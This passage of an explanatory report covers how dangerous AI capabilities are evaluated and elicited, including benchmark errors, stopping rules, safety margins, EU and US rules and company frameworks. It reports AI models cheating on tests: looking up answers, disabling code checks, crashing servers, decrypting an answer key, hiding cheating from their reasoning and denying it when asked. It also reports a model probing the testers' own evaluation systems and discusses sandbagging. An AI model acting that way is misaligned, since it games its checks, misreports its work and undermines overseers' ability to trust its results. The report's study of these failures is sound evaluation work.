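The test itself may also contain errors. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, in which a model acts as a customer-service agent. They looked for tasks that almost no model solved and on which the more capable models did relatively badly. Half of the 50 tasks had errors or ambiguities. For some, the answer key required the model to cancel a booking when the airline's written policy didn't allow it.

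The researchers had scored 13 models on the share of tasks each solved reliably, meaning five times out of five. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the models had reliably solved fewer than 2% of the flawed tasks. Removing tasks that models fail would always raise the score, so the result depends on the researchers' judgement that these tasks were faulty. They checked each one by hand. AI reviewers found over 90% of the same faults, but about a third of the tasks GPT-5 flagged had nothing wrong with them.

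### Why a score can be too high

A model may find the answer to a task instead of working it out, or satisfy the scoring program without doing what the task intended. Hamin and Edelman, of CAISI, searched the centre's past transcripts for both kinds of cheating:

| Test | What the model did | Runs in which cheating led to success |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | Searched online for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
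| SWE-bench Verified, which asks for fixes to real software | Looked up a later version of the software | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code so that it would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, which asks for an attack using a particular flaw | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

These are minimum rates, because the search may have missed some cases. Even a low rate can distort a result if the model rarely succeeds without cheating. If a model passed 10% of its CVE-Bench runs, including 4.8% that it passed by cheating, nearly half of its score would come from cheating.

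In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, all five models studied attempted to cheat on cybersecurity tests. The study counts unsuccessful attempts, which are much more common than successful ones. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated them.

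Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Checking their written reasoning was not enough either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases.

It isn't clear whether cheating increases with capability. CAISI describes research at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more on impossible versions of common tests. AISI saw no clear trend, but it looked at only five models from two companies, and most of its tasks had legitimate solutions.

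Testers can prevent some cheating by removing answers from the test environment and restricting internet access. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes running coding tests offline and limiting internet access in cybersecurity tests to software downloads and a list of approved websites. Blocking all access could make cybersecurity scores too low, because models also use the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation.

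Strict rules can have the same effect. CAISI used to forbid models from looking up more details about the vulnerability on CVE-Bench. It now lets them download and study the target's source code, as a human researcher often would, but they still can't look up a ready-made attack. The new rules also state that crashing the server without using the vulnerability counts as a failure. CAISI uses AI reviewers to look for violations, and found them more reliable when they had the intended solution.

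On a hacking test, though, cheating can itself be evidence of hacking ability. AISI once gave a model a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. Testers should mark the intended task as a failure but report the break-in attempt separately, because it is useful evidence about what the model might do to other systems. Finding an answer on a website, however, is weak evidence that a model could attack a network whose solution nobody has published.

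Lenient graders can inflate scores without any cheating. Kirgis and colleagues cite research showing that maintainers of the software in SWE-bench would reject half of the fixes that pass its automatic tests. When an AI model does the grading, the International Network advises testers to compare its marks with human marks on a representative sample. On a biology test, testers might look especially for answers that sound expert but omit a step the experiment depends on.

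Testers can also inflate a score by wrongly treating failures as spurious, which METR acknowledges is a risk of its method. Fixing the supposed cause and running the task again is safer than counting the run as a success, because the model may fail the second run for a real reason.

Another mistake is to report the best of several runs as typical. If a model succeeds in 30% of independent attempts, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 0.2% chance of succeeding all five times. Testers should state which figure they are reporting and how many attempts it allows. Anthropic tested several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 saved during training, and for many dangerous capabilities it reports the highest score among them. This is a cautious estimate of what the model could do, but it doesn't describe how the released version usually performs.

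Finally, the test may be easier than the real task. AISI's practice networks have no active defenders, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that they also lack defensive software and don't penalise a model for setting off alerts. An attack that sets off alerts, and that a real security team would stop, can therefore succeed. Testers should list such differences and limit their claims accordingly, or add defenders and test again.

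Unusual score patterns can help testers decide which transcripts to read first. METR suggests looking for success on a task far beyond the model's usual level, which might come from a lucky guess or a fault in the task. Failure on easy tasks may mean poor elicitation. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task could mean that the agent sometimes crashes or that the instructions are ambiguous.

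### One score, corrected in both directions

In this invented example, a developer runs 100 hacking tasks once each and treats a success rate of 45% as dangerous. The model succeeds in 40 runs and fails in 60. The testers read all 100 transcripts and sort them:

| First result | What the transcripts show | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Honest solution | 31 |
| Success | Cheating: six answers found online, three crashed servers | 9 |
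| Failure | Spurious: five refusals, four broken tools, three cut-off instructions | 12 |
| Failure | Trade-off: the model checked its work so carefully that it ran out of budget | 8 |
| Failure | Real | 40 |

They then make the corrections one at a time:

| Correction | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Fix the causes of the 12 spurious failures and rerun the tasks; seven succeed | 47 |
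| Mark the nine cheated runs as failures | 38 |
| Close the loopholes and rerun those nine tasks; four succeed honestly | 42 |

The corrected score is close to the original only because the errors nearly cancelled out. If the testers had read only the failed runs, their final score would have been 47%, and they would have called the model dangerous. If they had also counted all 12 spurious failures as successes without rerunning them, they would have reported 52%. If they had only removed the cheated runs, they would have reported 31%.

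The trade-offs could also change the verdict. If the testers adjusted the model's checking habits for those eight tasks and it then solved them all, the score would reach 50%. METR's guidelines allow them to make that adjustment or to count the failures. They should choose before they see the final results, or publish both figures. Even if they count the failures, 42% on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it doesn't show that the model is below the threshold.

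A developer that wants a low score has a reason to label successes as cheating. METR's guidelines treat a substantial fall in the score after testers remove or redo runs as evidence of gaming. They allow testers to alter and rerun a task because of suspicious successes only if the code has a clear bug, or if new human trials show that the task has become significantly easier. But METR wrote these guidelines in 2024, and testers now have to remove cheated successes routinely. An outside reviewer should therefore see the transcript of every success that testers remove and every failure they excuse.

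### Results that changed after publication

Anthropic lowered some of Claude Opus 4.6's scores in early 2026 after improving its search for cheating. One was its score on BrowseComp, which tests how well models find information online. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes how the model recognised the test, found its encrypted answers and decrypted them.

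The revisions were tiny. The best single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73% when Anthropic marked three more solutions as wrong. The new search also flagged 11 solutions from a version in which several agents work together. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, so marking all 11 as failures would have made the score too low. Scores may also be too low on other tests where testers count every cheated run as a failure, though models may cheat more on tasks they can't otherwise solve.

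METR (2026) made larger revisions to its time horizons in January, when it re-estimated them using more tasks and different testing software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had raised its horizon estimates for the strongest models. METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve that shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. An unnecessary penalty in the calculation had made these curves too shallow. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

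The horizon can also fall when performance improves. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve and pushed its halfway point towards longer tasks. A developer using a horizon as a danger threshold should therefore also look at the success rates behind it.

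For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could not settle on a figure at all. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in its standard scaffold. The estimate depended on what METR did with the cheated runs:

| Treatment of cheated runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
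| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Excluding the cheated runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the second estimate is so uncertain. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and from other test scores that OpenAI shared, that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on the developer's own measurements, which outsiders would want METR's test to check.

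Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks could narrow the range, but it would delay the result. METR says such an evaluation already takes at least one to two weeks, partly because several people have to review the runs it flags for possible cheating.

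## How can testers tell that they have tried hard enough?

Testers could almost always try something else, however long they have spent on a model. If the model completes a hazardous task, they know it can, but a failure shows only that it failed with the methods they used. They therefore need a good reason for stopping before they treat a failure as evidence of safety.

Testers might stop because the score has levelled off, because they have fixed the main causes of failure, or because a second team can't do better. They might also show that their methods recover an ability hidden on purpose, or that they have spent as much as the reference actor could. Any of these can be true even when the model is much more capable than the tests have shown.

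### When the score stops rising

Until late 2025, scores on cybersecurity tests usually levelled off early. Models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly just cost more. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with the models of November 2025. The institute allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular, an AI security company, allowed 1,000 turns per attempt in its own tests. The newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

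The success rate rose by roughly the same number of points with each doubling of the token budget. UK AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. The first 5.4 points take 2 million extra tokens, but beyond 50 million the same gain takes another 50 million. On a graph with a linear token scale, the curve would look nearly level by then even though it was still rising, so testers should check how much the last doubling added.

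In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) treated a model's performance curve as level if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling. By that standard, all ten models they examined on 71 capture-the-flag challenges, from OpenAI's o3 to Claude Mythos Preview, were still improving at 50 million tokens.

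The rule needs a large test. The FrontierMath sample in the same study had only 12 maths problems with five attempts at each, so a single late success would add 1.7 points and make a flat curve count as rising.

A curve can also level off either because the model has reached the limit of its ability or because the test has run out of hard tasks. On "The Last Ones", the practice network, two of five models levelled off before 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had probably reached its limit, while the newest, Mythos Preview, had completed most of the steps. Near the top of the scale, the test may have run out of hard tasks. UK AISI had this problem with its narrower cybersecurity tasks, the longest of which takes a person 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest ones nearly every time, even with 2.5 million tokens. In that situation, testers can learn more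 by using harder tasks but not by doing more elicitation.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* says the institute is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra tokens still let a model complete harder tasks. A budget of 50 million tokens may soon be too small. On MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't.

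### A level curve describes one method

McFadyen and colleagues also tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They raised the token limit, let models submit further answers after the first, and compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. These are the average gains in points:

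| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Tested limit | Gain from higher limit | Gain from further answers | Gain from ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
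| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The gains overlap, so they don't add up to a total. HealthBench is the most instructive row. A tester who raised its token limit more than 600-fold would see almost no improvement and might conclude that the models had reached their limit. But further answers and fresh attempts helped a great deal. (The last two figures count answers that beat the median score, so they aren't on quite the same scale as the first.)

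The higher limit had so little effect because the models hardly used it. In at least 99.5% of the HealthBench runs, the model kept giving essentially the same answer until the program stopped it. A fresh attempt avoids this because the model can't see its earlier answer. But the gain from ten attempts depends on someone picking the best one, which a novice with a medical or biological question might not be able to do.

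Splitting the budget into several attempts can also lower scores. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, so a tester has to try both.

Testers also can't learn much about the effect of retraining from a curve of scores against running time. In Che and colleagues' experiments on suppressed biology knowledge, a tester who refined prompts until the score stopped improving would have seen a convincing plateau, but far below the level that altering the model revealed.

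The effect of a larger budget also depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but did not meaningfully improve them on a test of defensive security work. Its method is easy to copy. The researchers rescored completed runs as if they had stopped at lower budgets, so one set of long runs gave a full curve of scores against budget. The lower part of such a curve is only approximate, because an agent that knew its budget was small might have worked differently.

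### Trying a better scaffold

METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them, and the scaffold then carries one out. One could object that AI companies' own coding tools must be better because the companies have tuned them to their own models.

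METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared models' time horizons under Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with their time horizons under two other scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. METR repeatedly resampled the results to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

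METR raised Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million because its performance hadn't clearly levelled off at the lower limit, but its preliminary time horizon barely changed. In McFadyen and colleagues' capture-the-flag tests, however, the same model, Opus 4.5, was still improving at 50 million tokens. A plateau on software tasks therefore doesn't show that the same model has plateaued on hacking tasks.

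The comparison is fairly good evidence that METR wasn't missing a large gain from two well-known tools, but weaker evidence about scaffolds in general. People normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond. METR thought small changes, such as telling agents not to give up early, might help moderately. It also tested GPT-5 instead of the version OpenAI had tuned for Codex.

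### Fixing the five leading causes of failure

METR's guidelines give a stopping rule based on reading transcripts instead of plotting scores. On a set of practice tasks, testers fix every spurious failure, meaning one that doesn't reflect the model's ability, and then work on the remaining failures. They can stop once they have addressed every major type of failure, or once they have addressed the top five and new types keep appearing.

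This rule's main attraction is that an outsider can check it. A reviewer reads the failed runs in the final test and confirms that each was a real limit or a trade-off. The testers must also have tried to fix that kind of failure, never have seen it in practice, or have already dealt with the five biggest causes of failure.

But the number five depends on how testers group failures. If 60 practice runs fail, testers who have dealt with five causes may have addressed 50 of those failures or only 15. Testers should report the share of failures that the five causes explain.

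New types of failure are also an odd reason to stop, because they can be a sign of progress. An agent that gets past a broken login, for example, may then fail at the next obstacle. New failures may instead mean that the model has many separate weaknesses, each hardly worth fixing. I would want to know whether the score was still rising with each fix.

METR also concedes that studying a model's wrong answers can miss techniques that improve its reasoning in general, because no pattern of failures points to them. Asking a model to think step by step is probably one such technique.

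### Bringing in a second team

The basic question in METR's protocol is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the result. Testers declare that they don't think so, and ideally a second team then tries. The testers don't have to rule out lucky improvements, since METR accepts that a team trying 100 strategies might hit on one that produces a large gain within a week.

If a developer's own team can't get much more out of a model in a month, METR considers this "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will without a large effort. "Moderately" seems about right, judging by a hypothetical example. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a simple, powerful trick exists, and that a competent team would have a 40% chance of finding it in a month if it exists. After one team fails, the chance that the trick exists falls to 38%. After a second, independent team fails, it is still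 26%. Real teams read the same papers and try the same things first, so the second failure would probably lower the chance by less.

A second team checks the first team's elicitation only if it works on the same tasks and tries to beat the first team's score. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) each ran independent tests on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Two sets of tests can cover more dangers than one, but that alone does not check either team's elicitation.

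METR also suggests, but doesn't require, running the whole procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the lock changes the final score. If the procedure fails to recover the hidden ability, testers have no good reason to trust a low score from it. Success is less informative, because researchers can hide only abilities they already know how to bring out.

### Spending what the attacker could spend

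Testers have a definite stopping point if their budget matches the reference actor's, but they often set budgets on other grounds. METR designed its example protocol to take about a month and cost less than $2 million, because a developer could plausibly pause for that long and pay that much. It set the token budget for each task to at least twice the cost of the human labour. METR granted that a model able to do the task at 20 times the human cost might still be worrying, but said that agents at the time generally made poor use of much larger budgets.

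Long runs are now cheap. UK AISI's attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Almost any attacker could afford several, so a tester who sets a much lower limit on a hacking task can't claim to have matched the attacker's budget.

Irregular proposes judging whether a cyberattack task is economically feasible by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In this invented example, it falls and then rises:

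| Token limit | Average cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $0.50 | 1% | $50 |
| 10 million | $2 | 8% | $25 |
| 50 million | $8 | 16% | $50 |

The cost per success is lowest at 10 million tokens. UK AISI suggests using this minimum to choose the token limit, so that testers don't pay for hopeless runs. Cost per success is a sensible way to estimate what an attack would cost, but its minimum is a poor guide to what the model can do. A tester who stopped there would miss every task that takes more than 10 million tokens, and those may be the most dangerous.

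### When access ends first

Outside testers may run out of time before any of these rules applies. In 2024, METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, and found that they did no better than the best public model it had already evaluated. But METR said it could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities. The models reasoned and planned well, small changes to the scaffold had improved their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable with more time than the ten or so days METR had.

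Not all of those failures would have been easy to fix. A METR researcher later estimated, from work on earlier models, that a little effort would fix about half of the failures METR labels spurious. Even so, a score that has just jumped after a few days' work is well below the highest score the model could reach. The US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report on o1 also described its results as preliminary and as a partial assessment at one point in time.

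METR compared o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts in total, on seven AI research tasks. It used two scaffolds, several time limits and varying numbers of attempts. With two hours, every agent beat the experts, but the experts gained more from extra time.

Human results like these help testers interpret a plateau. If people keep improving after an agent levels off, higher scores are still possible on the test, so the limit is in the agent. The cause could still be the agent's scaffold rather than the model.

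### Adding a safety margin

None of these rules can show that a score is the maximum, so testers can add an allowance for what they missed. Under METR's example protocol, they raise the measured horizon by an amount that depends on what the developer plans to do next. The allowance has to cover a more capable model if the developer plans a larger training run, or other people's fine-tuning if it plans to publish the weights.

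Suppose a model's success rates at METR's levels of difficulty add up to 4, which gives a horizon of 4.3 hours, and the developer treats 8 hours as dangerous. If the testers think that better elicitation could add half a level, the adjusted horizon is

$$H=\frac{4^{4.5}}{60}\approx 8.5\text{ hours}$$

and the model is over the threshold. Half a level always doubles the horizon, so a small error in the margin can change the verdict.

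METR gave no general figure for the margin. Its only firm threshold, a measured horizon of one hour, already allows for a further fourfold increase in effective training compute.

### Turning an improvement into training compute

To choose a margin, testers need to know how much elicitation has helped in the past. Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because ten points on a maths test may mean more than ten on a trivia quiz. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique.

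The derivation takes a model trained with compute *C* that scores *p*. With the technique, the same model scores *p\**. The next step is to find the compute *C′* that a model would need to reach *p\** without the technique. The gain is then

$$\mathrm{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

If the score rises by a steady *s* points with each doubling of training compute, reaching *p\** takes (*p\** − *p*)/*s* doublings, so

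$$\mathrm{CEG}=2^{(p^{*}-p)/s}$$

Suppose a model scores 40% on a virology test, each doubling of training compute adds 6 points, and a search tool raises the score to 54%. The 14-point improvement equals 2.33 doublings, so the tool raises the score as much as training with about 5 times the compute would. If 60% is dangerous, the model started 20 points short and would have needed about 10 times the compute to get there. With the tool, it is only 6 points short, so one more doubling would bring it to 60%.

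Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and could usually estimate only the minimum increase in training compute that would match a technique's benefit. For example, researchers had taught Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of maths and factual knowledge, so the tools were equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Most of the techniques in the survey were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase. The fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, though some techniques greatly increased the compute needed to run the model. Having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions to a maths problem was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute, but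 it multiplied the compute needed to run the model by about 200.

These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before anyone tests them, so applying the old factors to a new score would count those gains twice. The factors also vary widely between tests. For training a model to follow instructions, the factor was more than 3,900 on following instructions, but there was no gain on many other language tests.

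Eli and Joel, two researchers working with SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, later tried to estimate how such gains grow over time, but they produced only very rough figures and concluded that the data were insufficient. They also wanted experiments on how well techniques combine, which matters a great deal when setting a margin. In the virology example, two techniques worth a factor of 5 each would raise the score to 68% if their effects multiplied, but only to 54% if the second added nothing to the first.

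### Methods nobody has invented yet

A margin based on past gains can cover future methods as long as those methods help about as much as past ones did. That is a reasonable working assumption, but it can fail suddenly. In mid-2025, a cybersecurity tester had good reason to think that models wasted long runs, but by November models no longer did.

When developers test a model repeatedly, the margin only has to cover improvements made before the next test. Suppose new methods improve existing models each year as much as tripling their training compute would. A developer who tests every three months then needs a margin of about 1.3 times the training compute. A developer who publishes the weights and wants the result to hold for five years needs a margin of 243 times, and would be relying on a forecast that nobody can check in advance.

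METR's protocol describes running a new evaluation each time effective training compute doubles. Ten evaluations a year at $2 million each would cost $20 million, and METR thought that a much higher annual cost would start to strain the smallest frontier companies. Repeating a test can also mislead, because testers who rerun it until the score falls safely below the threshold may have got that score by chance. METR therefore tells testers to correct for stopping early.

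Later tests can also show whether an earlier margin was large enough. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models replicating out of control. It later estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 162 minutes, in line with the existing trend, and again found the risk low. The forecast held, but only over one small step, and the new estimate had a wide plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes.

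This check covers new models, but a developer also needs to retest old ones with new methods. If a model scored 40% at release and reaches 55% a year later with newer scaffolds and no other change, a ten-point margin was too small.

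## What do regulators, institutes and AI companies require, and what do they do?

None of the main official standards specifies how much a tester must fine-tune a model. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest. It lists fine-tuning among the techniques testers might use and requires them to match the abilities of people who could misuse the model, but it sets no minimum for training examples, spending or time. American and international documents are less specific. In their published tests, companies often remove a model's refusals, give it tools and let it run for a long time, but they seldom train it on the hazardous task itself.

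### What the EU Code asks for

The Code's safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models. Its Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must minimise under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. The appendix lists fine-tuning as one example, alongside prompt engineering, scaffolds, tools, running time and rate limits.

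The Code introduces that list with "such as" rather than "including", a word that its glossary defines as marking a required minimum. On a plain reading, a company can therefore satisfy this part of Appendix 3.2 without fine-tuning if its other techniques are good enough.

The next part is stricter, requiring companies to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are assessing, and to match the tools and scaffolds they expect people to use with the model. Prompting alone may be enough if the scenario is a student with an account, but not if it is a thief who can train the model. But each company writes its own scenarios, so it has a lot of influence over how much fine-tuning it must do.

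For security purposes, the Code defines "non-state external threats" as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A company could use this group as a starting point when it considers theft, but Appendix 3.2 doesn't call for this. The group may also be too weak for this purpose, because anyone who gets past security designed to stop it is probably stronger.

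The standard should rise over time, because the Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. After OpenAI published its work on maliciously fine-tuning gpt-oss, it became harder to argue that such training was too experimental to expect for an open-weight model.

Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, testers should have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering help to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The Code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

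According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the safety margins in a company's danger thresholds must also account for capabilities that its tests failed to elicit. A company that skips fine-tuning should therefore leave a larger margin, though the Code gives no formula for it.

### Which European rules bind

The European Commission describes the Code as a "voluntary tool" for complying with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, but companies can show that they comply in other ways. The Act itself is binding, and Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to carry out evaluations that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. It doesn't specifically require fine-tuning.

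The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and it can also test models itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand from a company, among other things, the model's weights, its source code and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" for such a test. The company may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

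With the weights and enough computing power, the Commission or its appointed experts could fine-tune a model on whatever data they chose. This is a stronger power than anything in the Code, but the Commission doesn't have to use it. The access it chooses must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so a company could argue that access through an interface is enough for a simple test.

The Commission may have difficulty finding experts to do the work. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the company, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence, but many of the people who have tested unreleased models did so while working with the companies.

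### American law and international guidance

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" (quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, 2025). The law doesn't require developers to fine-tune a model before testing it. But a developer that promises fine-tuning in its framework is then legally required to do it, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

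METR's example, written for an imaginary company, also shows how much a framework can leave open. One version sets a cybersecurity threshold at which an "elicited AI model" succeeds half the time on challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Two companies could adopt this wording and reach different conclusions about the same model if one fine-tuned it and the other only adjusted the prompt. METR doesn't present the example as its own recommendation.

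Congress has passed no law setting an elicitation standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, covers the subject in voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, which it first issued as a public draft. The guidance uses the term "performance optimisation", according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's own July 2026 guidance builds on NIST's.

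The network advises testers to adjust prompts and settings, record every change, and say whether safeguards were on. It wants these records so that others can judge whether the result is a "fair" test of the model. Its instructions on elicitation don't mention fine-tuning. They are meant for outside testers running ready-made tests that a computer can grade, and these testers often have small budgets and no access to the weights. The guidance leaves AI agents largely to other documents, including METR's protocol, which treats some fine-tuning as a minimum.

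| Document | Does it bind companies? | What it asks for on fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Nothing specific |
| EU Code, Appendix 3.2 | Only as a commitment by those that sign | Enough to match the relevant misuse actors |
| Regulation 2026/1755 | Yes | Access that could let the Commission do it |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
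| The international network's guidance | No | Nothing in its elicitation instructions |

### What companies promise

OpenAI has changed how its framework treats fine-tuning. The first version, in December 2023, committed OpenAI to testing versions of a model fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place. The April 2025 version calls for testing with the model's most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Whether to add fine-tuning now depends on the access people will have to the model, for example if its weights will be released.

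That change is consistent with the logic of reference actors and with what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But it protects less against theft and sandbagging, and either risk can be a reason to fine-tune a model even if OpenAI never intends to release its weights.

In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic assumed that jailbreaks and stolen weights were both possible, so it called for tests on models without harmlessness training. These models were to have at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and refusing less. Anthropic also said it would consider what a realistic attacker could gain from further fine-tuning, scaffolds and expert prompts, which is a weaker commitment than measuring those gains.

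Anthropic has since moved much of its safety argument into periodic risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to its danger thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new wording on AI research acceptable but harder to follow. He worries that the weapons threshold now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, and leaves out other routes to a weapon. Such a change affects elicitation, because testers have to elicit the specific ability that the threshold covers.

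In its first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest models after every sixfold increase in effective training compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In the February 2025 version, the company says it seeks to equip models with suitable scaffolds and "other augmentations" during tests. Neither version specifies how much to train a model on hazardous tasks. The closest the company comes to setting a target is still the "motivated bad actor" in its 2025 safety paper.

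### What companies reported doing

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared eight companies' published tests with Appendix 3.2. It found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Those companies may have done some elicitation without reporting it. The other three reported a good deal:

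| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version without refusals | Tests on chemical, biological and similar weapons | "Where relevant", with no list of tests | None reported |
| Tools | Weapons and cybersecurity tests | Cybersecurity tests | Cybersecurity tests |
| Scaffolds | Cybersecurity tests | "Where relevant" | Cybersecurity, AI research and deception tests |
| Repeated attempts | Five on long virology tasks | 12 on hacking tasks | 10 to 50 on hacking tasks, 50 on deception tasks |
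| Training on hazardous tasks | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The last row matters most for fine-tuning. OpenAI reported "custom post-training", but its example was a helpful-only model. Removing refusals doesn't teach a model to use an unfamiliar tool or keep it from stopping a task too early. A company could fill in all the other rows and still know little about what a well-funded thief could do with the model.

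Running budgets were also hard to compare. For AI research tasks, Google DeepMind described giving a model either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in total either way. Other results were reported with the number of attempts but not the length of each.

By 2026, testing models without safeguards had become routine in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the practice as standard, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 this way. Testers also removed refusals or safeguards in other areas, including biology (GPT-6.2 Astra) and influence campaigns (Claude Opus 5).

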